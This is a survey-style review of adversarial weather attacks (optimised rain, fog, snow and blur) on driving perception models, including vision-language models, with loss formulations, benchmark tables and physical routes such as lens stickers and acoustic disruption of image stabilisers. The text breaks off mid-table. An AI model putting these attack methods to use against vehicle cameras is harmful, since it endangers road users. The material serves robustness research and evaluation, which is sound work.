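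A water drop on a camera lens acts as a small extra lens. It can shrink the scene behind it or turn it upside down, and the drop is usually out of focus. A flow field could in principle turn a patch upside down, but the smoothness rules in these attacks heavily penalize such a warp or make it impossible. The raindrop attacks that blur what they cover are closer to the out-of-focus look of a real drop.

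Many cameras have a **rolling shutter**, which records an image row by row. If the scene moves sideways at 500 pixels per second and the camera takes 20 milliseconds to record all the rows, the last row ends up 10 pixels out of line with the first, and upright objects lean. At a steady speed, one number describes the whole warp, so a grid search over that number would test this effect more faithfully than Elastic does.

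## What do weather attacks do to driving perception?

Optimised rain can nearly disable an object detector, and optimised fog can shift a predicted steering angle by more than a radian. Both results come from single images and old models, and neither experiment measured how much ordinary rain or fog would have affected the same model. Researchers have since tested much newer driving systems in bad weather, but mostly with fixed, unoptimised settings.

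### How detectors and segmentation models are scored

A detector draws a box around each object and gives it a label and a confidence score. It can miss an object, invent one, mislabel one or put the box in the wrong place. Researchers measure how well a predicted box matches the true one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes measure 10 × 10 and one is shifted 2 units sideways, they share 80 of the 120 square units they cover, so the IoU is 0.67. If a correct detection requires an IoU of at least 0.7, this one doesn't count, even though the detector found the object.

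The usual score for a detector is the mean average precision (mAP). Suppose some test images contain two lorries, and the detector reports three: a correct one with a confidence of 0.9, a false one with 0.6 and a correct one with 0.5. In order of confidence, precision is 1 at the first correct report and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. If fog hides the second lorry, the average precision drops to 0.5. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all object classes.

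This score depends only on the order of the confidences. If fog lowers the three confidences to 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25, the average precision is still 0.83, but a car that discards detections below 0.5 no longer detects either lorry. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that research on detection in bad weather usually reports mAP instead of results at the threshold a deployed system would use.

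A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road, car or pedestrian. For each class, the intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels correctly given that label, divided by the number that have it in either the prediction or the truth. The mean over classes (mIoU) can change little even when the model fails dangerously on one class. With 20 classes, an attack that erases every pedestrian from the prediction and changes little else might lower the pedestrian IoU from 80% to zero, but the mIoU would fall by only about 4 points.

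### What the attacker optimises

The weather renderer can stay the same when the target changes from a classifier to a detector, but the loss has to change. In the notation used for classifiers, Zhai and colleagues attack a detector by solving

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σⱼ Lⱼ(f(A(x, δ)), T′ⱼ)

where each T′ⱼ is a false output that the attacker wants, such as a wrong label, a misplaced box or a low confidence. To hide a lorry, the attacker can set the desired confidence to 0 and use −log(1 − c) as the loss, where c is the detector's confidence. At c = 0.9 the loss is 2.3, and at c = 0.4 it is 0.5, so lowering the loss makes the lorry fade from the detector's output. To invent a lorry, the attacker sets the desired confidence to 1 at an empty spot.

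The simplest loss for attacking a segmentation model is the average cross-entropy over all pixels, but maximising it wastes effort on pixels that the model already mislabels. A pixel whose true label has a probability of 1% contributes a loss of 4.6, while a pixel at 51%, which is still right but close to flipping, contributes only 0.67. One remedy is to count only the pixels that the model still labels correctly. The best loss can vary from image to image, so *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) runs a set of ten pixel attacks and scores each image by the most damaging one. Some of these attacks made even some adversarially trained models mislabel all the foreground pixels.

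An attacker can also aim for a false output that looks believable. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a method that deletes one class, such as pedestrians, from the model's own output and uses the result as the target. The false output then changes with the real scene from frame to frame, whereas a target copied from another image would look out of place as soon as the car moved.

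### Optimised rain against object detectors

Zhai and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, a 2015 detector that proposes regions likely to contain objects and then labels them. They combined their rain renderer with RAP, an existing noise attack aimed at the proposal stage. They limited the rain as they had in their classifier tests, including allowing drops on at most 0.5% of the pixels.

They optimised the rain against a version of the detector built on the VGG16 network, then showed the same images to four versions built on other networks. The test images were 5,000 everyday photographs from COCO and 7,480 street scenes from KITTI, taken from a car. The table gives mAP in per cent.

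| Network inside the detector | COCO, clear | COCO, optimised rain | KITTI, clear | KITTI, optimised rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (attacked) | 43.8 | 2.2 | 74.6 | 5.6 |
| MobileNet | 41.1 | 8.3 | 72.3 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 75.8 | 15.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 55.0 | 27.5 | 78.1 | 17.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 56.8 | 19.7 | 78.4 | 18.2 |

RAP noise alone lowered the attacked model's KITTI score to 8.7, so adversarial rain was slightly stronger. But Zhai and colleagues tested ordinary rain only on classifiers, so the detection figures don show how much of the effect came from optimisation and how much from rain itself. This matters most for the four detectors that the attack didn't target, because on classifiers ordinary rain caused most of the failures that seemed to transfer between models. The same may be true of the detectors, although all five share the Faster R-CNN design, which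 could also help an attack transfer.

Detection is also a harder test than classification. Zhai and colleagues used an IoU threshold of 0.7, so a streak that shifts the edge of a box can make a detection count as wrong. Part of the drop may come from objects that the detector found but outlined badly.

More recent work on detectors has looked for damaging conditions without isolating the effect of weather. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to fill in masked parts of a scene so that a detector fails. The text prompts include fog, rain and snow, but also reflections, glare and dust storms. The generator can change more than the weather, so if the detector misses a lorry in one of these scenes, the cause could be an odd background instead of the fog.

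*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varies fog density and the height of the sun in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and measures how much the output of the YOLOv8 detector changes. Dense fog combined with darkness and partly hidden objects did the most harm. The paper tests only preset values, so it describes the range of simulated weather well but doesn't show what a search for the worst fog would find.

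### Optimised fog against steering models

Machiraju and Balasubramanian tested their fog generator on two networks that predict a steering angle from one camera image. One, AutoPilot, is a modified version of a design by the chip maker Nvidia, and the other comes from Comma AI, a driver-assistance company. The images came from a public driving dataset recorded by Sully Chen and were reduced to 128 × 128 pixels.

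Instead of setting a distortion size, they set α, the weight on the steering error during training, to 0.2. An α of 0.5 badly degraded the generated images. They set the desired deviation to 0.5 radians, or about 29° of the steering wheel.

To measure the effect of the extra loss term, they trained one generator with it and one without, fogged the same scenes with both, and compared the predicted angles. The predictions differed by an average of 1.09 radians for AutoPilot and 0.76 for the Comma AI model. With a different kind of generator, the differences were 1.31 and 0.58. These shifts are large, since AutoPilot's typical error on the clear test images was about 0.2 radians.

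But this comparison doesn't show how much worse the optimised fog was than ordinary fog. If the model predicts an angle of 0 for the clear image, +0.5 radians for ordinary fog and −0.6 for optimised fog, the two fog predictions differ by 1.1 radians, even though the optimised fog adds only 0.1 radians of error. The missing figure is the difference between the predictions for the clear image and for ordinary generated fog.

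A later experiment in the same paper, on training, allows a rough estimate of the effect of ordinary fog. Optimised fog moved AutoPilot's prediction by an average of 1.81 radians, apparently measured from the clear image. That shift can't be larger than the shift from clear air to ordinary fog plus the shift from ordinary to optimised fog, which averaged 1.09 radians. If both averages apply to the same images, ordinary fog must account for at least 1.81 − 1.09 = 0.72 radians. The same calculation for the Comma AI model gives at least 1.12 radians. Ordinary generated fog was probably enough to make both models useless, so the contribution of the optimisation is uncertain.

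It's also unclear whether a person could still work out the right steering angle from the generated images. Ten people compared these images with real photographs of fog, and on average about 48% of them found the optimised fog realistic enough, but nobody asked them where they would steer.

### Segmentation

Few researchers, if any, seem to have published a fog, rain or snow attack optimised against a segmentation model. The evidence on segmentation comes from pixel noise and unoptimised weather.

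Segmentation models are easy to fool with adversarial noise. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested PSPNet, a leading model of the time, on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from German and neighbouring cities. PSPNet's mIoU fell from 75.9% to 37.2% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, and to 11.1% when the limit was 8.

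*Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adds optimised noise to street scenes containing synthetic rain, passes them through a network that removes rain, and then runs segmentation and pedestrian detection on the result. Noise with a limit of 2 was enough to ruin the segmentation, while detection was less affected. The rain wasn't optimised, but the experiment shows a risk of cleaning images before analysing them, since the cleaning network gives an attacker another target.

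*Cityscape-Adverse* (2024) tested unoptimised weather by editing Cityscapes photographs with a diffusion model. Adding snow lowered the IoU for terrain from 64.8% to 5.4% and for motorcycles from 66.5% to 20.7%. Rain and fog did less damage. The drop for terrain is hard to interpret because a person might also label snow-covered grass differently. Edits that made the scene sunny were also among the most harmful, which suggests that some of the damage comes from the editing rather than from bad weather. These results are therefore a poor substitute for either a random baseline or an optimised attack.

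### Rain against vision-language models

Vision-language models connect images with text, and some newer driving systems build on them. In *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) optimised rain to mislead general-purpose models of this kind. Their main targets were versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. If "lorry" is the correct label and scores 0.30, while the closest wrong label scores 0.25, the attack aims to make the wrong label score higher.

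The attack first sets how strongly to blend a fixed rain layer into the picture. It then adjusts the brightness, density, length, width, direction and blur of the streaks, along with patches of light. The second step uses CMA-ES, a gradient-free search method that tries many combinations and moves towards the ones that work best. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 300 COCO images and, for comparison, includes an earlier attack that alters only the lighting.

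| Model | Clear | Optimised lighting | Optimised rain and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 46 | 35 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 64 | 42 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 84 | 58 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 51 | 54 |

The rain also lowered scores for image captions, such as from 72.1 to 46.6 for LLaVA-1.6, a model that can describe and discuss pictures. But Hu and colleagues compare their attack with attacks on light and shadow, not with random rain, so we also can't tell from these figures how much of the drop came from optimising the rain and how much from the rain itself. The limits on the attack are also loose, since the rain layer can make up as much as 70% of the blended image, which would leave only 30% of the original contrast. On three of the four models, changing the lighting alone had already caused more than half of the damage.

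None of these were driving models. Attacks on vision-language models for driving have mostly used methods other than weather-like perturbations. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses small pixel changes intended to disrupt the whole chain of reasoning from perception to decision. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a printed pattern to make such models give wrong driving commands. Both papers suggest that these models aren't inherently safe from optimised inputs, but neither tests weather.

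### Several sensors

Many driving systems combine cameras with radar or with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Some merge the sensor data into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. Attacks on these systems have generally used objects instead of weather. *AdvMTO* (2026) designs an object that hides itself from both camera and lidar, and the design accounts for bird's-eye-view models also using earlier frames. The related work it surveys includes camouflage, false lidar points and a patch that fooled models combining camera and lidar, even though it was visible only to the camera.

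That last result suggests that a second sensor might not protect a car from optimised fog in the camera image. But an attack that edits only the camera image doesn't change the lidar data, while real fog affects both sensors. According to *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024), simulated fog fills the lidar's view with false points, many of them at the height of tall vehicles.

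*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* also alters one sensor at a time to trace how an error in each spreads through the system. Altering only one sensor is more realistic for camera and radar, because fog hardly affects radar. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) applies 72 perturbations, including weather, to camera and lidar. It tests the 41 camera perturbations at five preset strengths, without searching for the worst case.

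Real snow can have the opposite effect from a renderer that adds only falling flakes. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) found that lidar detection improved in heavier snowfall in two real datasets. The falling flakes added noise, but objects returned more laser points, probably because snow had settled on them and made them larger.

### From one wrong frame to a wrong decision

A car receives many images per second, so a planner can ignore a lorry that vanishes for a single frame. The success rate that Liu and colleagues report depends heavily on how they defined success. They sprayed water on glass in front of a camera, recorded five seconds of video for each picture, and counted an attempt as successful if even one frame fooled the classifier. More than half of the attempts succeeded. At 30 frames per second, that rate would require only about one bad frame in 200 if frames failed independently.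 A planner would probably cope with errors that rare, unless they came in clusters.

Tests that measure the plan itself have used fixed weather. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) studied Alpamayo R1, a model that plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving and explains its choice in words. They used the atmospheric scattering model to add fog to 1,996 recorded scenes, and deliberately left out optimised attacks. Visibility in heavy fog was about 100 metres. The average error is the distance between the planned path and the path the car actually took.

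| Condition | Average error (m) | Explanation changed (%) | Plan shifted by more than 5 m (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.00 | – | – |
| Light fog | 2.06 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 33.8 | 47.3 |
| Mildest noise | 2.01 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| Strongest noise | 2.30 | 52.7 | 70.6 |

Heavy fog changed nearly half of the plans but made them only 9 centimetres worse on average, so many of the changed plans must have been about as good as the originals. The 5-metre threshold for counting a plan as changed is less alarming than it sounds, because the formula combines the shifts at all 64 points along the path. If every point moves equally, a combined shift of 5 metres means about 0.6 metres per point.

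The combined shift averaged 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest watching the explanations for signs of trouble. But such a monitor would also raise many false alarms, because even a one-word difference counted as a change, and the mildest noise changed 18% of explanations with no significant effect on the error.

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports both path errors and collisions for a driving model's planned path over the next three seconds. In clear images, the average path error was 0.69 metres and the planned path hit something in 0.29% of cases. The strongest snow raised these to 0.92 metres and 0.49%, fog to 0.82 metres and 0.45%, and rain to 0.75 metres and 0.48%. Rain increased path error the least but caused almost as many collisions as snow, so path error doesn't reliably indicate collision risk.

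*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a similar result for six planners that adapt while driving through synthetic weather. In the strongest fog, adaptation recovered 57.6% of the lost path accuracy but reversed only 23.3% of the rise in collisions.

Planning tests on recorded scenes still leave out a large part of driving, because the model's choices don't change what the camera records next. In a closed-loop test they do, so a small steering error can grow or correct itself. *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) ran a closed-loop test in heavy, unoptimised CARLA fog. A policy using only a normal camera completed 52.4% of its drives in the town where it had trained and 48.2% in a new one. With simulated thermal images added, the same policy completed 96.5% and 93.8%. Evidently,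 poor visibility caused most of the failures, and the resulting errors lasted long enough to end the drive.

Researchers have also searched for dangerous drives in simulation, varying the weather along with other conditions. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) searched over 426 variables, of which only four described the weather and 404 controlled the behaviour of other drivers. *ANTI-CARLA* (2022) varied rain, cloud, time of day and traffic in scenes of 30 to 60 seconds, and compared its search with random sampling. One of its example failures is a collision in heavy rain and dense traffic, but another happened on a dry road with few cars.

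A search in these studies could therefore do better because it found worse traffic rather than worse weather. To isolate the weather, researchers would need to keep the route and traffic fixed, let the fog or rain move naturally from frame to frame, and compare random settings with optimised ones over the whole drive.

### The US inquiry into reduced visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), handles naturally occurring sun glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD relies on cameras and is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras can't see well. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the agency opened the investigation in October 2024, after a Tesla using the system struck and killed a pedestrian.

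NHTSA has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. Among other things, it asked for records related to an internal Tesla document about radar, a sensor the company removed from its cars. The analysis was still open later in July, when the Chinese news report *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (快科技, 2026) described the requests.

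In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't detect that the cameras' view was impaired, or didn't warn the driver until just before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An update Tesla made after the pedestrian's death would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

These failures lasted long enough to matter on a real road, which was not a requirement for the single-image attacks. But nobody optimised the conditions to cause failures, and some of the crashes involved glare or dust instead of fog. The nine incidents also don't give a failure rate, because the reports don't include how far the cars drove in poor visibility, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

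## Could optimised weather occur in the world?

An algorithm arranges optimised fog, unlike the natural fog and glare in the Tesla crashes. Such fog could be possible on a real road in some senses but not others. An image may look like weather to a person but break the geometry of the scene. It may fit the geometry but be so improbable that no camera will ever record it. A person may also be able to cause an effect that nature wouldn't. Appearance, geometry, likelihood and human control therefore need separate tests.

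### Appearance

In the human study by Kaufmann and colleagues, each rater saw an image and several labels, one of which was correct. Raters could also mark the image as too corrupted to judge, though the instructions asked them to avoid this. Four people rated each image, taking about four seconds each, and the study used the majority answer.

The raters scored 95.4% on clean images, 92.0% on optimised warps and 90.0% on optimised snow. The difference between clean and snowy images is larger when only outright mistakes are counted. The study classed 4.2% of clean images and 3.2% of snowy images as corrupted or ambiguous, which leaves 0.4% and 6.8% respectively with a wrong label. Optimised snow therefore sometimes misled people, but far less often than it misled the classifiers.

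The study tested whether people could still recognise the object in each image, which is what the benchmark needs, but not whether the snow looked realistic. Another attack in the benchmark, Wood, covers the picture with a pattern of tree rings, and raters correctly labelled 91.4% of those images. That is slightly better than their score for snow, even though tree rings don't look like weather, so a high score isn't evidence of realism.

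Automatic quality scores have a similar gap. NIQE, which Gao and colleagues used to evaluate their haze, measures how natural an image looks overall. The recolouring attack cAdv got some of the best NIQE scores in their comparison, but in one of their examples it turned leaves an unnatural red. A good score also doesn't distinguish haze from a smear on the lens.

The studies that had students rate optimised rain and ten people judge generated fog came closer to testing realism. A stricter test would mix random and optimised snow from the same renderer and ask people to pick out the optimised images. Schmalfuss and colleagues say people couldn't tell their optimised snow from random snow, but they didn't run this test.

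### Geometry

In 2023, Schmalfuss and colleagues reviewed eight earlier weather attacks and found that only AdvHaze accounted for distances in the scene. None kept the weather consistent from one video frame to the next. More realistic weather renderers existed, and five in the review handled both distance and time, but they lacked the derivatives needed for an attack.

Four checks catch most violations of geometry:

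- Does fog hide distant objects more than near ones, and do nearby flakes look larger than distant ones?
- Do flakes and drops disappear when they pass behind an object?
- Does the density of the fog change gradually, without jumps between neighbouring pixels?
- Does the weather move plausibly between frames, so that a cloud between two objects stays there when the camera turns?

The Fog and Snow attacks in ImageNet-UA fail the first two checks because they draw onto a flat image. AdvHaze uses estimated distances and smooths the haze's density, but works on single images. Schmalfuss and colleagues' particle renderer handles distance, occlusion and movement between frames.

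A single image can rule out few fog patterns, because each pixel records light from its own line through the air and some arrangement of fog could produce almost any smooth pattern of density. Consecutive frames are a harder test because the same fog has to produce both views. If an attacker optimises each frame separately, the thickest patch might jump 5 metres across the road between frames. At 30 frames per second, the fog would have to move at 150 metres per second, or 540 km/h.

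Weather can pass all four checks and still be unusual for the scene. Schmalfuss and colleagues also added snow and rain to KITTI's street scenes, many of which show bright sunshine, and noted that this combination is uncommon in reality.

### Likelihood

When Kaufmann and colleagues tried 1,000 random versions of each image, accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 7.2% for their gradient search. Most images therefore had failures within the permitted settings, but random search rarely found them.

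If failures fill 0.1% of the space that the search samples, 1,000 independent draws have a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing them all. If 1,000 draws find no failure, we can be 95% confident only that failures fill less than about 0.3% of the space. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 1,000 frames in about half a minute, so a failure this rare could still matter on the road.

The 74.1% is also hard to interpret. Kaufmann and colleagues don't state which model they used or how they drew the random settings. In a separate test, they altered each image once at random, and three of the four classifiers scored below 74.1%, including ResNet-50 at 56.4%. Keeping the worst of 1,000 versions can only lower a score, so the 74.1% must come from a different model or set-up.

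The large difference between the two searches makes sense for attacks with many settings. Suppose an effect has 10,000 settings, each of which can raise or lower the loss by 0.001, and a rise of 1 is enough to change the label. An attacker who chooses every setting can raise the loss by 10. If the settings are random, the rises and falls mostly cancel, and the total is typically within about 0.1 of zero. A rise of 1 is then ten standard deviations from the average, which happens roughly once in 10²³ draws, too rarely for any fleet of cars to record.

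Real renderers are more complex than this example, but it shows how failures can be close to ordinary weather and still have a negligible chance of occurring. Kaufmann and colleagues started their attacks from random settings, and changing the random seed changed ResNet-50's average score by only about 0.1 points, so the gradient search evidently finds failures from almost any starting point.

Real weather could plausibly match the worst case when the simulated weather has only a few settings, such as overall density and brightness, because random draws can cover a small space well. In AdvHaze, though, the version with only two settings fooled classifiers on few images.

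Natural weather can also do harm just by getting heavier. The table adds figures for heavier random snow to Schmalfuss and colleagues' results for six optical flow models. As before, each figure is the change in a model's output, in pixels, and lower is better.

| Model | 3,000 random flakes | 3,000 optimised flakes | 5,000 random flakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 5.53 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 7.91 |
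| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 9.81 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 8.67 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 16.28 | 14.62 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 23.42 |

For RAFT, adding 2,000 random flakes had almost as much effect as optimising the original 3,000, and for FlowNet2 it had more. Flakes in real snowfall aren't positioned to mislead a network, but there can easily be more of them.

All these probabilities depend on how the renderer samples its settings, and snow that is rare in the renderer may be common in reality. Measuring the real frequency would require a large dataset of real weather, and none of the attack papers attempts this.

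### What a person can cause

People can produce real haze. For *O-HAZE*, Ancuti, Ancuti and colleagues (2018) photographed 45 outdoor scenes with and without haze from haze machines, so that other researchers could test methods for removing haze from images. They needed almost still air, and waiting for it was the main reason the project took more than eight weeks. The scenes extended no more than 30 metres from the camera, and the team used a fan to spread the haze as evenly as possible.

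Uniform haze resembles AdvHaze's weak version. To copy the strong version, someone would have to keep thick and thin patches in chosen places in front of a moving camera. The trouble Ancuti and colleagues had with the wind suggests this would be extremely difficult, although they weren't trying to do it.

**Films and drops on the lens.** An attacker has far more control over the lens, because a pattern there stays in the same part of the image as the camera moves. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a translucent sticker that makes a classifier output a chosen wrong label. It reports a success rate of 49.6% on ImageNet classifiers, and in one demonstration the classifier labelled a keyboard as a "computer mouse" from most angles and distances.

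Other researchers tested a coloured translucent sticker on the driver-assistance system of a Tesla Model X, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023). An earlier survey, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), describes an attack that places a colour film between the lens and the object.

Unlike these films, the raindrop sticker of Guesmi and colleagues imitates weather. All of them require access to the camera. Someone with that access could also cover the lens, although a faint film is probably harder to notice. Drops can also do harm without an attacker, since the sprayed water that fooled the classifier of Liu and colleagues landed on the glass by chance.

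**Sound and image stabilisers.** Many cameras have stabilisers that use motion sensors to detect shaking and compensate for it. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that uses sound to disturb these sensors. The stabiliser then corrects for movement that isn't happening, which blurs the image. The blur can make a detector miss an object, mislabel it or report one that isn't there.

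In an early trial, Ji and colleagues blurred road photographs with ordinary editing software. Slight sideways blur lowered a detector's confidence in one car from 0.997 to 0.919, and with moderate blur the detector no longer found the car. The full attack searches for damaging blur using only the detector's outputs. They report that it worked against four research detectors and a commercial one.

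In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of sound on a webcam without a stabiliser. The webcam filmed 100 photographs on a monitor, and YOLO11, a recent object detector, analysed the video. At the most damaging pitches, the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5 fell by nearly 10%. The researchers fixed the webcam rigidly to the loudspeaker, so the experiment provides little evidence about sound that reaches a camera through the air. They state that adversarial training can't defend against such attacks because they happen before the image exists, but they didn't test this. A model trained on similar blur might well perform better.

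Hardware also limits the blur that sound can cause. According to Bouzidi and colleagues, optical stabilisers typically reach their limit when the image shifts by 1% to 3% of its width. In an image 299 pixels wide, that is about 3 to 9 pixels, whereas the ABBA blur attack allowed shifts of about 120 pixels. Vibration also leaves a double edge around objects instead of an even smear.

*TPatch* (2024) describes a printed patch activated by blur, which is produced with sound. The paper acknowledges that a blur designed on a computer may be hard to produce this way, so its method first estimates which blurs sound can easily cause and uses those as the possible triggers. This makes the perturbation set smaller, but the blurs in it are more likely to be achievable.

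*Banshee* (2026) uses sound against cameras on motorised mounts, causing much larger movements than those behind ordinary blur. The paper suggests comparing the movement visible in the video with the movement the sensors measure, because the two diverge during an attack. The system can then limit how fast the mount turns, which reduced the attack's success. Soundproofing can also help, but it adds weight and cost, and a strong enough sound may still get through.

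### Is the worst case a useful stress test?

The obvious objection to weather attacks is that nobody can control the weather. Schmalfuss and colleagues agree that manipulating it is "clearly impossible". They defend their attack as a test of how models perform in the worst weather, which they consider more realistic than worst-case pixel noise.

Kaufmann and colleagues use optimised snow for a different reason. They want to prepare models for attackers whose methods nobody can predict, such as advertisers who alter adverts to get past ad blockers. Their snow stands in for whatever an attacker might invent, so it doesn't have to be likely to occur. This also means that the benchmark doesn't directly test how models cope with snowfall.

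Guo and colleagues point out that motion blur often occurs by accident and that bad actors could also exploit it. This makes blur a more plausible threat than snow, provided the attack uses only movements that a camera or object can really make.

The stress-test argument is weakest on likelihood. Engineers may test a bridge against the strongest wind expected in a century because they can estimate how often such a wind occurs. No such estimate exists for an optimised snowfall, and if it depends on the exact brightness of hundreds of flakes, its chance of occurring may be practically zero. A model that fails in it could still be safe in every snowfall a car will meet.

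Optimised weather could still be useful if it showed which models are safest in natural weather, but the evidence on this is mixed. The six optical flow models rank almost the same under random and optimised snow, with only RAFT and SpyNet changing places, and random snow doesn't need an optimisation that can take days.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared six versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-UA. The two that were adversarially trained on pixel noise were the two worst under random versions of the attacks and the two best under optimised versions. The optimised ranking may be more relevant to someone worried about a tampered lens, but the random ranking is probably more relevant to ordinary snowfall, provided the random attack's settings resemble real snow.

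Optimised weather is more likely to occur in the world when the effect has few settings, because real weather may then match the worst case. For effects with many settings, researchers could search for a failure and then test how much it depends on exact details. With snow, for example, they could keep the amount and wind direction fixed, redraw the position and brightness of every flake, and count how often the model still fails. If it fails in half of the new versions, real snow could plausibly cause the same problem. If it fails in none of several thousand, the problem probably depends on an arrangement of flakes that a camera is unlikely ever to record.

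## How is a model tested on attacks it was not trained against?

A model trained on optimised snow usually performs better on that snow, but it may have learned only the quirks of one renderer, such as the shape of its flakes. To find out whether a defence works more generally, researchers test it on held-out attacks, which the developers did not use to train or tune the model.

The ban on tuning is easy to overlook. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a network, none of them on snow, then tests them all on optimised snow and publishes the best. The team has still used the snow test to choose its model. Even if all 20 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will score about 1.9 points above the average.

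For the 2020 version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues advised against adversarial training on the six test attacks but encouraged training on others. For the 2023 version, Kaufmann and colleagues ruled out any use of the test attacks and supplied eleven others for tuning. They also required defenders to let the attacker compute gradients, because a defence that only hides its gradients can stop PGD without making the model more reliable.

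Training on random weather is a borderline case. The 2020 advice allows a model trained on random fog to be tested on optimised fog, because its training included no optimised fog, but the training images did contain similar clouds. Its score would be much better evidence of how well it withstands the search for a damaging pattern than of how well it copes with an unfamiliar effect.

### Scores relative to a trained defence

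An accuracy of 40% may be poor under one attack and excellent under another, so Kang and colleagues compare each model with networks trained on that attack. Their adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), is the best accuracy they could reach on attack A at distortion size ε by adversarial training on A, whether at size ε or a different one. If networks trained on fog at three different sizes score 60%, 66% and 68% on fog of size 4,096, the ATA at 4,096 is 68%.

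The score for one attack, called UAR (unforeseen adversarial robustness), adds up a model's accuracy at six distortion sizes and divides by the sum of the six ATAs:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

Here M is the model under test. A UAR of 100 means M does as well overall as networks trained on the attack. The score can go above 100 because the ATAs on ImageNet come from one type of network, ResNet-50, and a better network might beat them.

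The six ATAs for Fog are 85.8, 83.8, 79.0, 68.4, 67.9 and 64.7, which add up to 449.6. A standard ResNet-50 has a Fog UAR of 15.8, so its six accuracies add up to 0.158 × 449.6, or about 71. Its mean accuracy is therefore about 12%, compared with 75% for the networks trained on Fog. The UAR doesn't show how accuracy varies with attack size. The ResNet-50 could be 71% accurate at the smallest size and 0% accurate at the other five, or about 12% accurate at all six.

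Dividing one sum by another also keeps the score stable. In the JPEG attack, which alters an image in its compressed form, even the trained networks reach only 1.1% accuracy at the largest size. If the UAR were an average of six separate ratios, one more percentage point of accuracy at that size would raise that size's ratio by 91 points and the whole score by 15. With sums, it raises the score by only 0.3 points.

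The overall score, mUAR, is the mean of the UARs for six attacks: L1 pixel changes, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor, which covers the image with stripy noise. Kang and colleagues left out L∞ and L2 because most defences train on one of them. But L1 is closely related to both, so it isn't entirely new to those defences. Since the ATAs are published, anyone can compute a model's mUAR with 36 test runs and no further adversarial training.

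### How the six distortion sizes are chosen

Testing a model against an attack at only one size can mislead. Kang and colleagues trained a network on L2 pixel changes. It seemed to resist small elastic warps well, but tests with larger warps showed that little of its resistance carried over. They therefore use six sizes for each attack.

1. Find the smallest useful size. This is the largest ε at which a network trained on the attack is still about as accurate as an ordinary network on clean images (within 3 points of 87%).
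2. Find the largest useful size. This is the smallest ε that either pushes the trained network below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
3. Double ε repeatedly from the smallest size to the largest, and compute the ATA each time.
4. Choose the six sizes whose ATAs are closest to those of the L∞ attack, measured by the sum of the six differences.

For Gabor, the ten sizes range from 6.25 to 3,200, and there are 210 ways to choose six of them. The table shows the result for ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. Kang and colleagues used this subset because adversarial training on the full set would have taken too much compute. Each cell gives the ATA in per cent, with the distortion size in brackets. L∞ and L2 sizes are in brightness levels out of 255.

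| Attack | Smallest size | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Largest size | Mean ATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.6 (1) | 82.1 (2) | 76.2 (4) | 66.9 (8) | 40.1 (16) | 12.9 (32) | 60.5 |
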